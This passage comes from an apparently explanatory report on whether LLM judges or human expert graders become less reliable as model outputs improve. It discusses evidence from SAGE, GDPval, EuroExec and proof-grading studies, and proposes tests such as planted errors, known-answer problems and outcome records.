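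Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested how consistent judges and people are as answers get closer in quality. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers for the easy version, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six for the hard version. Thirteen judges compared every pair of answers in both orders, and 20 graduate students did the same for a sample of 50 questions. The table gives the share of pairs on which a judge's or student's verdicts in the two orders conflicted.

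| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14% | 44% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

Both the judges and the students became much less consistent on the hard version. The students' figures are not directly comparable with the judges', because Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different students but to the same judge. The students' conflicts therefore include disagreement between two people. Giving the two orders to two different judges would make the comparison fairer.

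### Has the judge fallen behind, or have the experts?

If the judge agrees with experts less often on stronger models' outputs, and the outputs' closeness in quality doesn't fully explain the drop, the judge may be missing mistakes that the experts recognise. The experts may also be missing mistakes themselves. If they agree with each other as often as before, the first explanation is more likely, but this doesn't prove it, because two experts can agree while overlooking the same subtle error.

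The best evidence that judges grade stronger models less accurately comes from problems with known answers, where correctness doesn't depend on expert opinion. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, judges missed far more of the strong models' wrong solutions than of the weak models'. Luong and colleagues found related failures in expert-graded proofs, where their judge sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct proofs that took an unconventional route. Stronger models might well produce more of both kinds of proof. GDPval adds evidence from ordinary professional work, where its judge fell further below the human baseline on capable OpenAI models. But if this happened because the judge favors models from its own family, it could have the same problem with a weaker OpenAI model.

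EuroExec's results are harder to interpret. The judge's rubric scores were too low for the three weakest models and too high for the three strongest, with the error rising steadily from −0.32 points for Mistral Large to +0.40 for Fable 5. A judge that is too easily impressed by polished answers would produce the high scores, but experts who avoid the ends of the scale would produce both the high and the low ones.

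The evidence that experts fall behind mostly shows that they are inconsistent. SAGE's students contradicted each other more often on close answers, and Raina's students barely agreed, but neither result shows that people systematically miss what a judge can detect. Second opinions are better evidence that experts fall behind. When an independent assessor reviewed disagreements about citations in the 2024 TREC competition, the assessor sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human grader. In GDPval, other experts reviewed a sample of tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional, and they judged GPT-5's work better in 23% of their ratings. The reviewers could apparently tell that the first expert had ruled against GPT-5, which may have made them less willing to disagree.

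Neither of these re-examinations compared the mistakes experts make when grading weak models with those they make when grading strong ones. They show that human grades are often wrong or open to dispute, but not that this happens more often as models improve. The case that judges fall behind is therefore stronger for tasks with a right answer. Nobody has yet shown which explanation is correct for open-ended professional work.

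### Tests that can separate the two

Experts and the judge can both grade solutions to problems with known answers without seeing the answer key. If the experts reject most of the wrong solutions and the judge doesn't, the judge has fallen behind. The reverse result would suggest that the experts have. A wrong final answer proves that a solution has a flaw, but a right one doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound, so the test is better at catching flawed solutions that were accepted than sound ones that were rejected. Proofs written for a proof assistant such as Lean avoid this problem because software checks every step, though most research mathematics hasn't yet been written that way.

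Giving the judge an answer key changes what is being tested, but it can keep grading accurate. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare final answers with the correct ones, and its verdict matched the human grade on 791 of 800. A reference solution may have helped the cheap proof judges in the same way, by leaving them less to work out themselves. However, this method requires someone who can write a correct reference, and the judge may penalise good solutions that differ from it.

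QEDBench assigned two experts to each problem where possible and had a third resolve their disagreements. It told graders to assess the logic of the proof, not its similarity to a reference. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of human-graded proofs, allowed graders to abstain when a proof was beyond their expertise or too convoluted. After several hundred proofs, it also began giving them a summary of possible issues written by o4-mini, which was instructed not to give a verdict.

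Help from a model can make experts better graders, but it can also lead them to repeat the model's mistakes. The researchers checked for this by comparing how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the summaries began. A rise would have suggested a problem without proving one, since experts who catch more real errors may also agree more often with a good judge. Anyone using this method to test a judge should at least take the summaries from a different model family.

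Suppose a specialist takes 60 strong legal memos that have passed careful review and plants one serious error in each of 30. The judge and a fresh group of experts then grade all 60. If the experts reject 25 of the altered memos and the judge rejects 12, the judge is worse than the experts at catching errors of that kind. The 30 unaltered memos are needed to check whether a grader also rejects sound work, since a grader that rejected everything would catch every error.

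The result depends on who plants the errors. Human specialists tend to plant mistakes that specialists know to look for, while a language model may produce ones that a judge can easily spot. It's best to use both sources and report their results separately. LLMBar similarly includes wrong answers designed to look appealing. Feng and colleagues found that judges with more conflicting verdicts on SAGE also tended to make more errors on LLMBar, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across 13 judges. Consistency is therefore a useful first screen when judges differ widely in ability, but it can't show whether the judge or the experts are right about a particular output.

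Some professional work can eventually be checked against an outcome that doesn't depend on any grader. Raina and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's predictions with the Court's actual rulings. Across 60 analyses, the students' ratings of the model's reasoning had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether its prediction was right. This doesn't discredit the ratings, because the Court found a violation in 77% of the cases. Always predicting a violation would have done as well as two of the three prompts, and better reasoning could have improved on that strategy in only about five cases. The Court also had information that the model lacked, including the parties' submissions.

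Outcome records can also contain mistakes. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked a 2019 dataset of rulings from the same court. Of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations, only 1,143 were. The court had declared many of the others inadmissible without deciding whether there had been a violation. Another difficulty with business or medical advice is that the outcome usually shows only what happened under the advice someone followed, not what would have happened under the alternative.
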